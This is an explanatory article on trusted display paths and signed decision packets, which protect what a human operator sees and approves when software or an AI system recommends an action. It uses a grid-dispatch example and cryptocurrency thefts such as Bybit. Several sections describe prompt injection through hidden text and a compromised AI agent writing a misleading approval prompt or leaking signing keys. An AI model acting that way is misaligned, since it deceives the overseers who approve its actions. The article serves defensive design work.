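# Trusted display paths and signed decision packets: protecting what a human operator sees and approves

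## What the operator sees and why it needs protecting

A trusted display path is the chain of hardware and software that carries information to a person's screen without letting other software alter it. A signed decision packet is a structured record of one recommended action, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The two should be used together wherever a person must approve an action that software recommends and then carries out, as is now common with AI systems. The trusted display path grew out of military computer security in the early 1980s. The signed decision packet is newer and has no standard name; designers of closely related records call them mandates, effect descriptors or action cards.

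In a hypothetical case, an AI system monitors a regional electricity network and advises the dispatcher, the person in charge of switching, to open breaker N-14 and move 12 megawatts to feeder S-3 for 30 minutes. (A breaker is a switch that can interrupt a live circuit, and a feeder is a line that carries power out from a substation.) The dispatcher reads this on a screen and presses "approve". Control software then sends commands to the substation.

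Most people would describe that as one event. It contains four separate things:

- what the AI system recommended, which is a piece of data that left the model's software;
- what the screen showed, which is a pattern of pixels that some display program drew;
- what the dispatcher approved, which is whatever the software attached to the button press;
- what the equipment executed, which is a set of commands on a wire.

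Different programs may handle each of the four, and nothing makes them agree by default. The screen might show N-41 where the recommendation had N-14. The list of pending recommendations might refresh half a second before the click, so that the approval applies to the item below. The command to the substation might lack the time limit, leaving the 12 megawatts on S-3 all evening. In each case the log can look normal, because the dispatcher did approve something and the substation did receive an approved command. An investigator who has only the line "approved 14:32" cannot tell which step failed. Trusted displays and signed packets are meant to keep all four the same and to leave evidence that they were.

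*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines this goal for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own through tools such as a command line. The definition has four conditions. A trusted component must derive the description of the action from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it. The description must highlight the facts that matter for security. It must reach the person, and the answer must come back, over a channel where the agent cannot draw, cover anything up or answer for the person. Finally, the approval must not allow any other action to run. Weng's prototype implements the description and the check before execution, but assumes that the channel exists. Computer security researchers have called such a channel a trusted path for more than forty years.

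### Trusted computing base and trusted path

The classic definition of "trusted path" is in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The US government's Computer Security Center published the criteria in August 1983, and the Department of Defense (1985) adopted them as a standard, with small changes, two years later. The trusted-path requirement appears not to have changed, judging by *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions. The criteria gave buyers a scale for how far they could rely on a computer with classified data, from D, for systems that had failed the evaluation for any higher rating, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

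The scale is based on the idea of a trusted computing base. The Department of Defense defined this as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, software and firmware (the software built into a device). More generally, it is everything that must work correctly for a given security property to hold. "Trusted" here means that a part's failure would break the guarantee, not that the part is known to be reliable, so a designer wants as few trusted parts as possible. At class B3, the base had to control every access to data, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test.

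The contents of the base depend on the property in question. If the property is that the dispatcher's screen shows the real recommendation, the base includes the program that turns the data into text, the graphics software and the operating system underneath. A spreadsheet on the same machine is outside the base, provided that the operating system actually isolates it from those parts.

A trusted path connects a person to that base. In the Orange Book's glossary it is a mechanism by which someone at a terminal can communicate directly with the trusted computing base, which only the person or the base can activate, and which untrusted software cannot imitate. The requirement grew with the class:

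| Class | What the Orange Book required |
|---|---|
| C1, C2, B1 | No trusted path |
| B2 | A trusted path for initial login and authentication, which only the user may start |
| B3 | A trusted path whenever the user needs a definite connection to the trusted computing base, for example at login or for a change of security level; either side may start it, and the user must be able to tell it unmistakably from other channels |
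| A1 | The same as B3 |

Login was protected first because a login screen is easy to fake. Someone can leave a program running on a shared terminal that displays a perfect copy of the usual prompt. When the next person types a name and password, the program stores both, prints an error message and exits. The real prompt then appears, and the victim assumes they made a typing mistake. Anderson and Vaughn (1991) explain in *A Guide to Understanding Identification and Authentication in Trusted Systems* that a trusted path is required because a program masquerading as the trusted computing base could otherwise trick users into giving up their passwords. They add that authenticating the machine to the user is as necessary as authenticating the user to the machine. Passwords only authenticate the user. According to Anderson and Vaughn, the requirement starts at class B2 because that is the first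 class in which the operating system has enough internal structure to support a trusted path.

A B2 system would protect the dispatcher's password at login but would not have to protect the approvals made during the rest of the shift. It would also let only the user open the trusted path, whereas a recommendation from an AI system arrives unannounced. The B3 wording allows the trusted side to open the path too. Anderson and Vaughn give the example of a system that tells a user, over the trusted path, that a requested change of security level has gone through.

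Approval also differs from login in the direction that sensitive data flow. At login they flow inwards, from the keyboard to the trusted computing base. An approval needs that path and the outward one, from the data to the pixels, which is the trusted display path. The Orange Book required a small part of this. From B2 upwards, the system had to notify a terminal user immediately of every change in the user's security level and display the full security label on request. That covers one fact about the session, but a dispatcher needs the same assurance for the entire content of a recommendation.

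Some commercial systems extended the trusted path beyond login. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* describes a symbol that appears at the bottom of the screen whenever the user is dealing with the trusted computing base, and whose absence should count as a warning. However, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2016) observed in *Measuring the success of web-based spoofing attacks on OS password-entry dialogs* that desktop operating systems still often asked for passwords in windows that offered "scant evidence" of a trusted path. Users have even less evidence that an approval screen is genuine, because its content is new every time, while a password box always looks the same.

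### The patent on trusted-path commands

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large American computer maker, developed an early design that protects the approval of a command as well as the login. Its engineers filed for a US patent in February 1990. The European version, Zurko, Mason and colleagues (1991), *Method for executing trust-path commands*, made the design public. The American patent, Zurko, Casey and colleagues (2003), *Method for executing trusted-path commands*, was issued almost thirteen years after the filing.

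The inventors started from the fact that users do nearly all their work through untrusted software such as text editors and general-purpose operating systems. When that software passes a request to the trusted computing base, the base cannot determine whether the user made the request or the software garbled or invented it. The base also cannot guarantee that anything untrusted software displays is correct. Earlier systems dealt with this by handling sensitive commands entirely in trusted code, including the parser, which turns typed words into a form the machine can execute. Parsers are big because they have to handle abbreviations, options in any order, odd spacing and missing parameters, and every extra line of trusted code makes the base harder to verify.

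Zurko and colleagues noticed that the reverse job is much easier. Users can type the same command in dozens of ways, but once the parser has reduced it to a single binary form, a short piece of code can turn that form back into one standard sentence. So the parser can stay outside the trusted computing base as long as the display goes inside. The first claim, which is the part of a patent that defines what it legally covers, has these steps:

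1. Untrusted software parses the command.
2. The parsed command goes to the trusted environment.
3. The user sees a representation of the parsed command through a trusted path.
4. The user signals, again through a trusted path, whether the display matches what he or she intended.
5. If it does not, the system blocks the command.
6. If it does, the trusted environment executes the parsed command.

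The method's strength comes from using the same parsed command in steps 3 and 6. If the untrusted software has mangled the request, the user sees the mangled version and can refuse it. According to the patent's description, the trusted computing base first copies the parsed command into its own memory buffer, so the untrusted software cannot swap it after the user has answered. The user must confirm commands that change data, but not those that only display it. For commands that change data, the screen also indicates what the result will be.

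The fit with the dispatcher's case is close but not exact. Claim 1 concerns a command "issued by a user", so the user already knows what the display should show. The dispatcher had no plan to open N-14 until the AI system proposed it, and has to judge whether the action is acceptable, which is harder than judging whether the machine interpreted a command correctly. The description comes closer than the claim to covering the approval of AI recommendations. It mentions in passing that when an application has issued the command, confirmation ensures that the user accepts what the untrusted software proposed.

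Zurko, Casey and colleagues (2005), *Processing trusted commands in trusted and untrusted environments*, is a second patent from the same application, but its first claim has no display step. Users identify themselves over a trusted path, their commands arrive over an untrusted one, and the trusted side runs a security check before executing each command. This check would stop users from exceeding their rights, but it would not stop software from altering a command in a way that stays within those rights, such as by changing which breaker a dispatcher opens. Display and confirmation first appear in claim 3. In claim 4, a second user sees the command and confirms that it is legitimate, much as a shift supervisor might countersign a switching order.

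### Digests, signatures and public keys

In the patent, the terminals are attached to one trusted computing base. The dispatcher's recommendation, however, may start in a data centre, cross a company network, appear in a control room and end as a command in a substation, and no single trusted computing base covers that whole path. Cryptography compensates by letting the receiving machine detect whether data was altered in transit, although it cannot prevent the alteration.

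A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short fingerprint of fixed length, called the digest. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing 12 megawatts to 21 in the input gives a completely different one. Some inputs must share a digest, since there are more possible inputs than digests, but a good hash function makes it infeasible to find them. A digest can therefore stand in for the whole record. If a substation controller computes the digest of the command it has received and gets the value in the approval, the command matches the one approved. Weng uses a hash this way to tie each approval to one exact action.

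A hash function computes a digest from the bytes of its input, so "12 MW" and "12.0 MW" have unrelated digests even though an engineer would read them as the same instruction. Every machine involved must therefore write the data in exactly the same way, known as a canonical form.

A digest alone does not show where the data came from, because anyone who can alter the recommendation can also replace its digest with a new one. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing software combines the private key with the data's digest to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data, but cannot use that key to make a new signature. An intruder who changes 12 to 21 can still recompute the digest, but cannot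 produce a matching signature without the private key, so the check fails.

A valid signature shows only that a person or machine used a particular private key on exactly these bytes. If a thief has the key, or if malicious software feeds the wrong data to the signing program, the signature will be valid even though the key's owner never intended to sign that data. The signature on yesterday's approval is also still valid today, so designers add time limits and a nonce, a value used only once, to stop an old approval from passing as a new one. The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. Organisations either install the right keys beforehand or rely on certificates, in which an authority signs a statement that a given key belongs to a given name.

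The dispatcher cannot check a packet's signature by eye, so software has to check it and then draw the text. If an intruder controls that software, it can verify an authentic packet for N-14 and display N-41. Signatures protect the data only between machines, so the dispatcher also needs a trusted display path to protect it between verification and the screen.

### What integrity of display means

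The Department of Defense defined data integrity as the state in which computerised data match the source documents and have not been accidentally or maliciously altered. Integrity of display extends this to what a person sees. A display has integrity if it represents the actual recommendation and software outside the trusted computing base has not changed, hidden or added anything that matters. A display can lack integrity even when the data are intact. If a window cuts off the last line, which contains "for 30 minutes", the dispatcher is misled even though every byte in memory is correct.

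Secrecy is a different property from integrity. A visitor who photographs the screen breaks secrecy but leaves integrity intact. If someone alters a recommendation before it is encrypted, the encrypted connection still keeps it secret, but its integrity is already lost. The Orange Book emphasized preventing disclosure, which made sense for classified files. For a dispatcher, integrity usually matters more, since an outsider who learns about a half-hour transfer does less harm than one who can edit it.

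Integrity also does not make the recommendation true or wise. Feeder S-3 may already be near its limit because a sensor has failed and the AI system has relied on its last reading. The signature will still be valid, and the display will accurately show the dispatcher bad advice. An accurate display is still useful, because a dispatcher who knows S-3 can reject bad advice only if the screen shows it as it is.

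A faithful display does not ensure that the operator understands it. A dispatcher can misread it, or approve the fortieth request of the shift without reading it. Weng therefore leaves comprehension out of the definition and compares the guarantee to that of a hardware wallet, a small device that shows the details of a cryptocurrency payment on its own screen before the owner confirms it. The wallet can ensure that the amount on the screen matches the amount in the transaction, but not that the owner looks at it.

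## Where a recommendation can be altered on its way to the operator

The recommendation to open breaker N-14 passes through six stages. Sensors and databases supply the source data, the AI system sends a recommendation message, a program translates the message into words, a screen shows the words, the dispatcher answers, and control software executes the action. An attacker or an ordinary fault can change something at any stage, often without the dispatcher noticing.

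Five properties can fail on the way to the operator: integrity, origin, freshness, faithful wording and binding. Data have the right origin if they come from the claimed source, and they are fresh if they are current and not a replay of old data. The wording is faithful if the text the dispatcher reads means the same as the data behind it. Binding ties an approval to one action, so nobody can use it for another.

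### From the sensor to the switch

An attack can start with the source data. Someone who can tamper with a sensor, the line from the substation or the database of readings can make feeder S-3 look half empty when it is nearly full. The AI system then draws a sensible conclusion from false figures, so its recommendation looks plausible to the dispatcher. If the other displays in the control room use the same readings, they will be consistent with the recommendation. Invented readings violate origin, altered readings violate integrity, and replayed readings violate freshness. The Stuxnet malware replayed old readings to hide its sabotage of Iranian uranium centrifuges. AI systems based on language models also read text, such as maintenance notes and emails. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, which the AI system may follow. This technique is called prompt injection.

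The recommendation message may cross several servers and a company network before it reaches the control room. Anyone who administers one of these machines, or has broken into one, could change N-14 to N-41 (an integrity failure) or insert a recommendation that the AI system never made (a failure of origin). Either way, the dispatcher would see a normal entry in the usual list. They could also delay a genuine message for an hour without altering it, so that it is no longer fresh when it arrives. DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange that later closed, lost about $308 million to altered messages in May 2024. North Korean hackers had compromised a device at the exchange's wallet provider and used it to manipulate the exchange's transaction requests, according to the MSMT, a team through which 11 states monitor sanctions on North Korea.

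The message contains codes and numbers, perhaps a breaker identifier, a power level and a duration of 1,800 seconds, which a template or a language model turns into a sentence. Whoever controls that step can drop the time limit or describe the opening of a breaker as routine balancing, and the dispatcher will read a clear sentence that seems harmless. The message itself is unchanged and its signature is still valid, so it passes checks of origin and integrity. The wording can also be wrong without an attacker, for instance if a programmer divides the seconds by 100 instead of 60 and the half hour becomes 18 minutes.

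Text that is correct in the database can still appear wrong on the screen. A browser, the graphics software and the operating system all handle it on the way, and malicious code in any of them can draw N-14 where the text has N-41. If the approval screen is a web page, the company that supplies the page can change what it shows, and so can anyone who breaks into that company. The dispatcher sees whatever the attacker chooses, most likely what the dispatcher expected to see. An investigator who examines only the database will find no trace of the attack.

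The dispatcher's answer then has to travel back. Malicious software on the workstation can press "approve" itself, which gives the answer a false origin, and the dispatcher may notice only that an item has vanished from the list. It can also attach a real click to a different recommendation, which breaks binding, or reuse yesterday's approval, which breaks freshness. In both cases the dispatcher sees an ordinary confirmation. If an attacker instead sends repeated requests until the dispatcher carelessly approves one, that approval is genuine, so none of the five properties is broken.

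Finally, control software turns the approval into commands. An attacker who controls this software can open N-41 when the dispatcher approved opening N-14, carry out the approved switching twice, or act without approval. Binding fails, and the dispatcher sees "completed" next to the right recommendation until network measurements show otherwise.

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, apparently suffered an attack at this last stage in late October 2026. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) gives an estimated loss of $6.3 billion and reports that Binance's partners helped to freeze roughly $3 billion of it. Binance found no evidence of leaked private keys. In its preliminary account, the attacker got into an engineer's laptop, used it to reach an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals from there. Even a perfect approval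 screen does not protect against requests that enter the system behind it.

| Stage | Threat | Matching protection | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | False, altered or replayed readings; hidden instructions in text | Signed and dated readings; comparison with independent sensors | A faulty sensor that signs its own wrong reading; misleading text in genuine documents |
| Recommendation message | Altered, invented or delayed message | Signature, nonce and expiry time | Bad advice signed with a valid key; messages that never arrive |
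| Translation into words | Missing or misleading description | Trusted renderer that works from the packet itself | Facts missing from the packet; actions the renderer cannot interpret |
| Screen | Software that covers, hides or replaces text | Trusted display path | Faults in the trusted display software |
| Operator's answer | Software that answers for the operator or moves the answer to another action | Trusted input; signature over the digest of the displayed action | Careless or forced approval |
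| Execution | A different, repeated or unapproved command | Check of the digest just before execution; single use | Commands that bypass the check |

No protection in the table repairs damage from an earlier row. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sorts failed approvals by whether the fault lies in what the person sees, what their device signs or what the system executes. All three come after the AI system has proposed an action, so an approval mechanism could pass all the paper's tests and still deliver bad advice.

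### The Bybit theft

The theft from Bybit on 21 February 2025 is probably the most expensive failure of an approval screen so far. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept ether, the Ethereum network's currency, in a cold wallet, which stays offline except when money moves. The wallet was a program on the network that carried out an instruction only if enough authorised signers had signed it, three out of six according to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*. The signers reviewed each transaction on the website of a company called Safe and then signed it with a hardware wallet.

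The attackers started by compromising a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to preliminary findings from Safe and the security company Mandiant, summarised in heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. They then hijacked the developer's active sessions with the cloud service behind Safe's website, which forced them to keep to the developer's working hours. They added their own code on 17 February. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that Sygnia, which investigated for Bybit, dated the change to 19 February. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the site kept working normally unless Bybit was about to move money out of its cold wallet.

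On 21 February Bybit's staff began what looked like a routine transfer. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* quotes Ben Zhou, the chief executive and the last of the three signers, as saying that all the signers saw the correct address and URL.

The signers had actually signed an instruction for the wallet to run the attackers' code with the wallet's own authority. The attackers submitted the instruction themselves, since the wallet accepted instructions from anyone who could supply three valid signatures. The code replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one that the attackers controlled, without moving any money. The attackers then emptied the wallet. Two minutes after the theft, the malicious code on Safe's website was gone.

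Rivas and colleagues count 401,347 ether among the stolen assets. The MSMT values the loss at $1.46 billion, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts it at about $1.5 billion. Bybit (2026) reported in August 2026 that it had recovered about $48.4 million of this and that roughly another $30.5 million was frozen.

Bybit (2025) stated that two outside firms had found no sign of a compromise in its infrastructure. Safe's team said, in a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation, that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in the wallet program or the website's source code. Both statements may be correct. The signatures were genuine, and the wallet did what three authorised people had signed. The failure was that the text on the website did not match the data sent to the signing devices.

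The signers' best chance of noticing the alteration was on their hardware wallets, but what these displayed is uncertain. Rivas and colleagues reconstruct two possibilities. Some devices would have listed the fields of the transaction, including one that had changed from an ordinary payment to a call that runs outside code. Most of the other fields were long strings of characters, and Bybit had legitimately used the same setting in January, so even a careful signer might have let it pass. Other devices would not have shown readable details. Zhou admitted that he "didn't check fully" what was on his device, according to Cyfrin. His carelessness would be easier to blame if the device had shown a readable description of the transaction.

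Requiring three signatures makes deception much harder only if the signers check the transaction independently. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of deceiving any one signer. If three signers check in independent ways, the chance of deceiving all of them is one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same web page, the chance remains one in ten. The signers in the Bybit theft were close to the second case. Sikder reports that investigators found the same altered code in the browser files of all three. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) argue in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that a whole group of signers can endorse the same malicious request if they all trust one compromised service. They want at least one participant in every such group to check the request independently.

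Adding a second company does not guarantee this independence either. WazirX, an Indian exchange, needed three signatures from its own staff and a fourth from Liminal, its custody provider. It still lost $230 million in July 2024, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three WazirX devices, according to the MSMT. The attackers' method is less clear than at Bybit, but security researchers suspect they altered the requests before the signers received them.

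### Four attackers to design against

No approval system can withstand an attacker who controls every part of it, so designers state in advance which parts an attacker may control. This statement is called the attacker model, or threat model. For AI recommendations, the main threats are a compromised AI system, host computer or network, and a dishonest insider. A design that protects against one of these can fail against another.

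Weng assumes that an attacker controls everything the AI system does and writes, including its text on the terminal, but not the separate program that checks its actions or the channel that carries approvals. Under this model, a small trusted program on the dispatcher's workstation could be enough in the control room. It would draw the approval card directly from the packet, so a packet for N-41 would produce a card for N-41 whatever the AI system wrote about it.

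That program is useless if the attacker controls the workstation's operating system, because the attacker can then repaint the card and click the button. This is a realistic worry, since in October 2024 hackers compromised several employees' devices at Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency company, and stole about $50 million, according to the MSMT. Kodathala and colleagues assume the attacker controls the agent's host computer. Their design puts the check on a separate server and the approval on the user's phone. This requires trusting both the server and the phone, and they explicitly exclude attacks that compromise the phone.

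A server and a phone also add network connections. If the designer trusted the company network and left messages unsigned, an intruder on that network can change N-14 to N-41 before the recommendation reaches the server, and the server, phone and workstation will all process the false message normally. A signature and a nonce prevent this, but they don't guarantee delivery. If load on S-3 rises and the AI system withdraws its recommendation, an attacker on the network can block the withdrawal, leaving the dispatcher to approve a packet that is genuine and unaltered but out of date. A short expiry time limits how long the outdated packet remains valid.

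An insider may not need to break any of these protections. The engineer who maintains the trusted renderer can change it, and the administrator who registers approvers' phones can register an extra one. In both cases, every signature will still be valid. Organisations can divide these powers among several people, but Syed and colleagues warn that shared administrator credentials or recovery secrets can make supposedly separate services fail together.

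The insider model is relevant even to a company that trusts all its staff. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the Safe developer was dishonest, but whoever held the developer's sessions could change the website as a dishonest developer could. The case also shows that a threat model is too narrow if it covers only an organisation's own machines, because Bybit's were apparently clean and the hostile code came from a supplier.

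Syed and colleagues tested their design for cryptocurrency withdrawals against a stronger attack than it was meant to withstand. The design allows for a compromised service that prepares the transactions, but relies on a separate service to certify what customers have confirmed. While the certifying service was uncompromised, the prototype rejected 1,200 bad requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones. When the researchers deliberately compromised that service, malicious requests went through, although an independent spending limit still capped the total. The tests used synthetic records and not a working exchange, but the idea would transfer to the electricity network, where the operator could limit how many megawatts approved recommendations may move in an hour, whatever the approvals contain. An attacker could still use up the allowance every hour, so the limit would delay harm more than prevent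 it.

### When the AI system writes its own approval request

Even if a bank customer's laptop is infected with malware, a separate trusted device can read the payee and amount from the payment data. With AI agents, the system that would take the action often also writes the approval request. Weng describes this problem as "the renderer is the adversary", because the person relies on the system's own description of the action, and that system may be compromised.

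The compromise might come from instructions hidden in a document, a malicious add-on tool or tampering with the model. In each case, a single attacker controls both the recommendation message and the text that describes it. The message can contain N-41 while the text has N-14 and a convincing reason for opening N-14 at that hour. A language model can also misdescribe an action by mistake.

Kodathala and colleagues recount that researchers demonstrated misleading approval prompts in AI coding tools in 2025 and 2026. According to Weng, the vendors who received one such report classed the problem as outside their threat models. This is defensible only if users know that the prompt does not protect them from a compromised agent, and few people would guess that from a dialog box that asks for permission.

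Several familiar protections help little here. Sending a narrated prompt to the dispatcher's phone prevents the AI system from clicking the approval itself, but the system still controls the wording. Kodathala and colleagues describe the result as approval of a description rather than an action. Signing the prompt only shows that the misleading text arrived exactly as the AI system wrote it.

Weng requires the description to be derived from the action itself. This avoids the problem, but it can be much harder to do than for a payment, because the action may be a low-level computer command, possibly one an attacker has disguised. Weng accepts that no program can interpret every such command, and proposes that the approval screen label the rest as uninspectable instead of presenting them as safe. The dispatcher's case is easier because a switching action has a few well-defined fields.

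The AI system's own explanation can still be useful, because the dispatcher will want to know why S-3 can take the extra load. Kodathala and colleagues put this explanation in one region of the approval card and label it as untrusted. The dispatcher could then read the AI system's reasons next to a breaker number and a time limit taken directly from the packet.

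## What a signed decision packet contains

An approval card can show the right breaker and time limit only if the packet contains both in a form that needs no interpretation. In the dispatcher's case, the packet might look like this in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values:

```json
{
  "format": "switching-packet/1",
  "packet_number": 48213,
  "requested_by": "grid-advisor-2",
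  "action": "open_breaker_and_move_load",
  "breaker": "riverside/N-14",
  "move_to_feeder": "riverside/S-3",
  "power_kw": 12000,
  "duration_s": 1800,
  "evidence": [
    {"reading": "riverside/S-3/load", "sha256": "PLACEHOLDER"}
  ],
  "policy_version": "switching-rules-7",
  "issued": "2026-12-04T14:31:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T14:36:00Z",
  "nonce": "9f2c41d07be85a6633c0e1f4a7d2b918"
}
```

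The names and values are illustrative. The signatures travel alongside the packet, because a signature cannot cover itself.

| Field | Purpose | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Identifies the rules for reading the other fields | Old software misreads or skips a new field |
| Packet number | Counts the packets from one system | Nobody notices that a packet is missing |
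| Requesting system | Names the system that recommends the action | A packet from a training simulator looks like a live one |
| Action and typed arguments | Define what should happen | Each program interprets free text in its own way |
| Target | Identifies one piece of equipment | The command reaches a breaker N-14 at another substation |
| Units | Give each number its size | 12 megawatts becomes 12 kilowatts |
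| Evidence references | Identify the data behind the recommendation | An investigator cannot tell which reading of S-3 the AI system used |
| Policy version | Identifies the operating rules in force | After a rule change, nobody can tell whether the approval complied with the old rules |
| Issue and expiry times | Limit how long the packet is valid | A morning approval still works in the evening, when S-3 is full |
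| Nonce | Makes each packet unique | The controller cannot tell a copied packet from a new request |

An argument is a detail of the action, such as the power in kilowatts. A typed argument accepts only one kind of value, so if it must be a whole number, the software rejects "about 12". If the action were described in a sentence, the software would have to infer the value and could get it wrong.

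The packet must include both an expiry time and a duration, which are easy to confuse. The dispatcher has until 14:36 to approve this packet, and the load then stays on S-3 for 1,800 seconds.

Software must check the signature to verify the name of the requesting system, and showing which model ran under that name takes separate evidence. The evidence field contains digests of the original readings to keep the packet small. Somebody still has to store the readings themselves, because a digest can be used to check a reading but not to recover it.

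Units are easy to get wrong, as the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of signed formats for purchases by AI agents, shows. Its *Payment Mandate* section defines the limits of a permitted price range as whole numbers of cents, but the example below that definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00. A programmer who follows the example will write 100 for a hundred-dollar limit, and a verifier that follows the definition will enforce a limit of one dollar. The reverse mistake would raise a limit a hundredfold. Field names such as "power_kw" make such mistakes less likely by putting the unit next to the number.

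In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a problem with how AP2's Python software checks the target of a payment, the merchant. The software compares merchants' unique identifiers only if both are filled in. Otherwise it compares names and websites, so a different merchant with the same name and website can pass as the approved one. Other parts of a payment system might still catch the substitution, but a packet format can prevent it by requiring the unique identifier.

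### Canonical form and the digest

Programs can write the same packet in different ways, which is why the digest needs a canonical form. These two shortened packets have the same meaning:

```json
{"power_kw": 12000, "breaker": "N-14"}
```

```json
{"breaker":"N-14","power_kw":1.2e4}
```

They differ in spacing, field order and how they express 12,000. The first is 38 bytes long and the second is 35.

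Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, give rules that turn both into one text. Their document is RFC 8785, part of the series that also contains the internet's technical standards, although this one is informational and not itself a standard. Software that follows it does four things:

1. It removes the spaces and line breaks between elements.
2. It writes every number and string in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1.2e4 becomes 12000.
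3. It sorts the names in each object, including objects inside other objects, but leaves lists in their original order.
4. It stores the result in UTF-8, a standard way of representing text as bytes.

Both packets then become:

```json
{"breaker":"N-14","power_kw":12000}
```

The digest is h = SHA-256(canonical packet). It might appear in a log as `5b1f…e09a` (a placeholder, not a computed value). Kodathala and colleagues use the same formula in their approval design and exclude the AI agent's free-text explanation from the hashed data. The agent can therefore reword its reasons without changing the digest, and the approval covers only the action. A control room might want to preserve the explanation too, since it may have persuaded the dispatcher, and could do so by storing a separately signed copy.

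The rules cover only how data are written, so they do not treat 12 megawatts as equal to 12,000 kilowatts, or 14:31 in London as equal to 15:31 in Paris. They also leave the characters inside strings unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent look identical on screen but give different digests. These failures are mostly safe, because a failed check makes the dispatcher lose a good recommendation rather than execute a bad one.

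A more dangerous failure is for two different packets to pass as the same one. JSON numbers have limited precision under RFC 8785, so whole numbers are reliable only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. The next two whole numbers have the same canonical form, so two packets that differ only in which of these they contain would share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing longer numbers as strings. They also forbid repeating a name within an object. If a packet had two "breaker" fields, the program that draws the approval card might use the first while the controller used the last.

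A receiver must therefore first confirm that the text obeys these restrictions, then check the content against the application's rules, then verify the signature, and stop if any check fails.

Designers can avoid canonical form by signing the exact bytes they send. JSON Web Signature, a widely used standard, converts the data into a string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores that survives transmission unchanged, and the receiver checks that string as it arrived. AP2 uses this approach for the merchant's description of a purchase. But people cannot read the string, so a program has to produce a readable copy, which can be wrong. For example, AP2's *Checkout Mandate* documentation prints a sample purchase in readable form with a price of 199.0, but the encoded text below it decodes to a price of 19900. This is harmless in documentation, but on an approval screen the same kind of mismatch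 would mislead the approver, as it did at Bybit.

### The chance of a repeated nonce

The nonce in the dispatcher's packet is a random number of 128 bits, written as 32 characters. Nothing prevents two packets from getting the same one by chance, but the probability is easy to estimate. A million nonces form about 500 billion pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^128. The chance of any repeat is therefore

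P ≈ (10^6)^2 / (2 × 2^128) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-27,

or about 1.5 in 10^27. The length matters a great deal here. With 32-bit nonces, a million packets would contain more than a hundred repeats on average.

The calculation assumes a good random number generator, but two copies of a virtual machine started from the same saved state might produce identical numbers. The receiver also has to store each accepted nonce, but only until its packet expires, because the receiver rejects expired packets anyway.

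Each packet has a sequence number because random nonces have no order, so the control room can't use them to detect a missing packet. If packet 48,213 never arrives, the control room can notice as soon as 48,214 does. This would help against the attacker who blocks the AI system's withdrawal of an outdated recommendation, but only once a later packet gets through.

### The producer's signature and the approver's signature

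The dispatcher's packet needs two signatures over the same digest. The AI system's software, or a signing service next to it, signs to show where the recommendation came from, and the dispatcher's device signs to show who approved it. Without the dispatcher's signature, the recommendation is still just a proposal, and if that is the only signature, an investigator can't tell whether the AI system made the recommendation or an intruder invented it.

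In some systems, one server signs everything after an operator clicks a button. The signature then shows only that the server recorded a click, and anyone who controls the server can produce the same record without a click. To hold the operator responsible, an investigator needs a signature from a key that the server cannot use.

Kodathala and colleagues point out that even a signature from the dispatcher's own device doesn't show that the dispatcher saw the action unless the software that drew the approval card displayed the action accurately.

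### Storing, replacing and revoking keys

The AI system should not have access to the producer's key. If the AI agent can read the key, instructions hidden in a maintenance note could cause it to leak the key or sign something false. A common solution is a hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key. The module protects the key against theft but does not protect against bad requests from an authorised program. The dispatcher's key can be on a phone or a smart card that requires a fingerprint or PIN for each signature.

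*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists several ways keys can fail. Malware can steal them from memory, and a weak random number generator can make them guessable. A key created in ordinary memory may be exposed briefly before it moves into protected hardware. A key may also pass as one for another role if its label does not identify its role. In the control room, the list of trusted keys should therefore record that the AI system's key may sign recommendations but never approvals.

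Organisations replace keys periodically so that a key stolen without their noticing does not stay useful forever. They must keep the old public keys, and the dates each was valid, to be able to check old approvals. Aviv and colleagues warn about losing this ability, and add that signatures kept for many years may outlast the security of the algorithm behind them.

Revocation means withdrawing a key before it expires, for example because the dispatcher has lost a phone. Every receiver must then reject new approvals signed with that key. Approvals from before the loss should remain valid, but a thief can put any issue time into a packet to make a new approval look old. The receiver therefore needs independent evidence of when the approval existed, such as an entry in a log that the key's owner cannot edit.

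### AP2's mandates and trusted surface

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes the chain of three signed records in AP2's first version, from 2025: an Intent Mandate for the user's goal, a Cart Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the payment. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has only two types, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper about the risk of wrong payments, still used version 0.2 on 20 November 2026. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that standardisation will continue in working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys.

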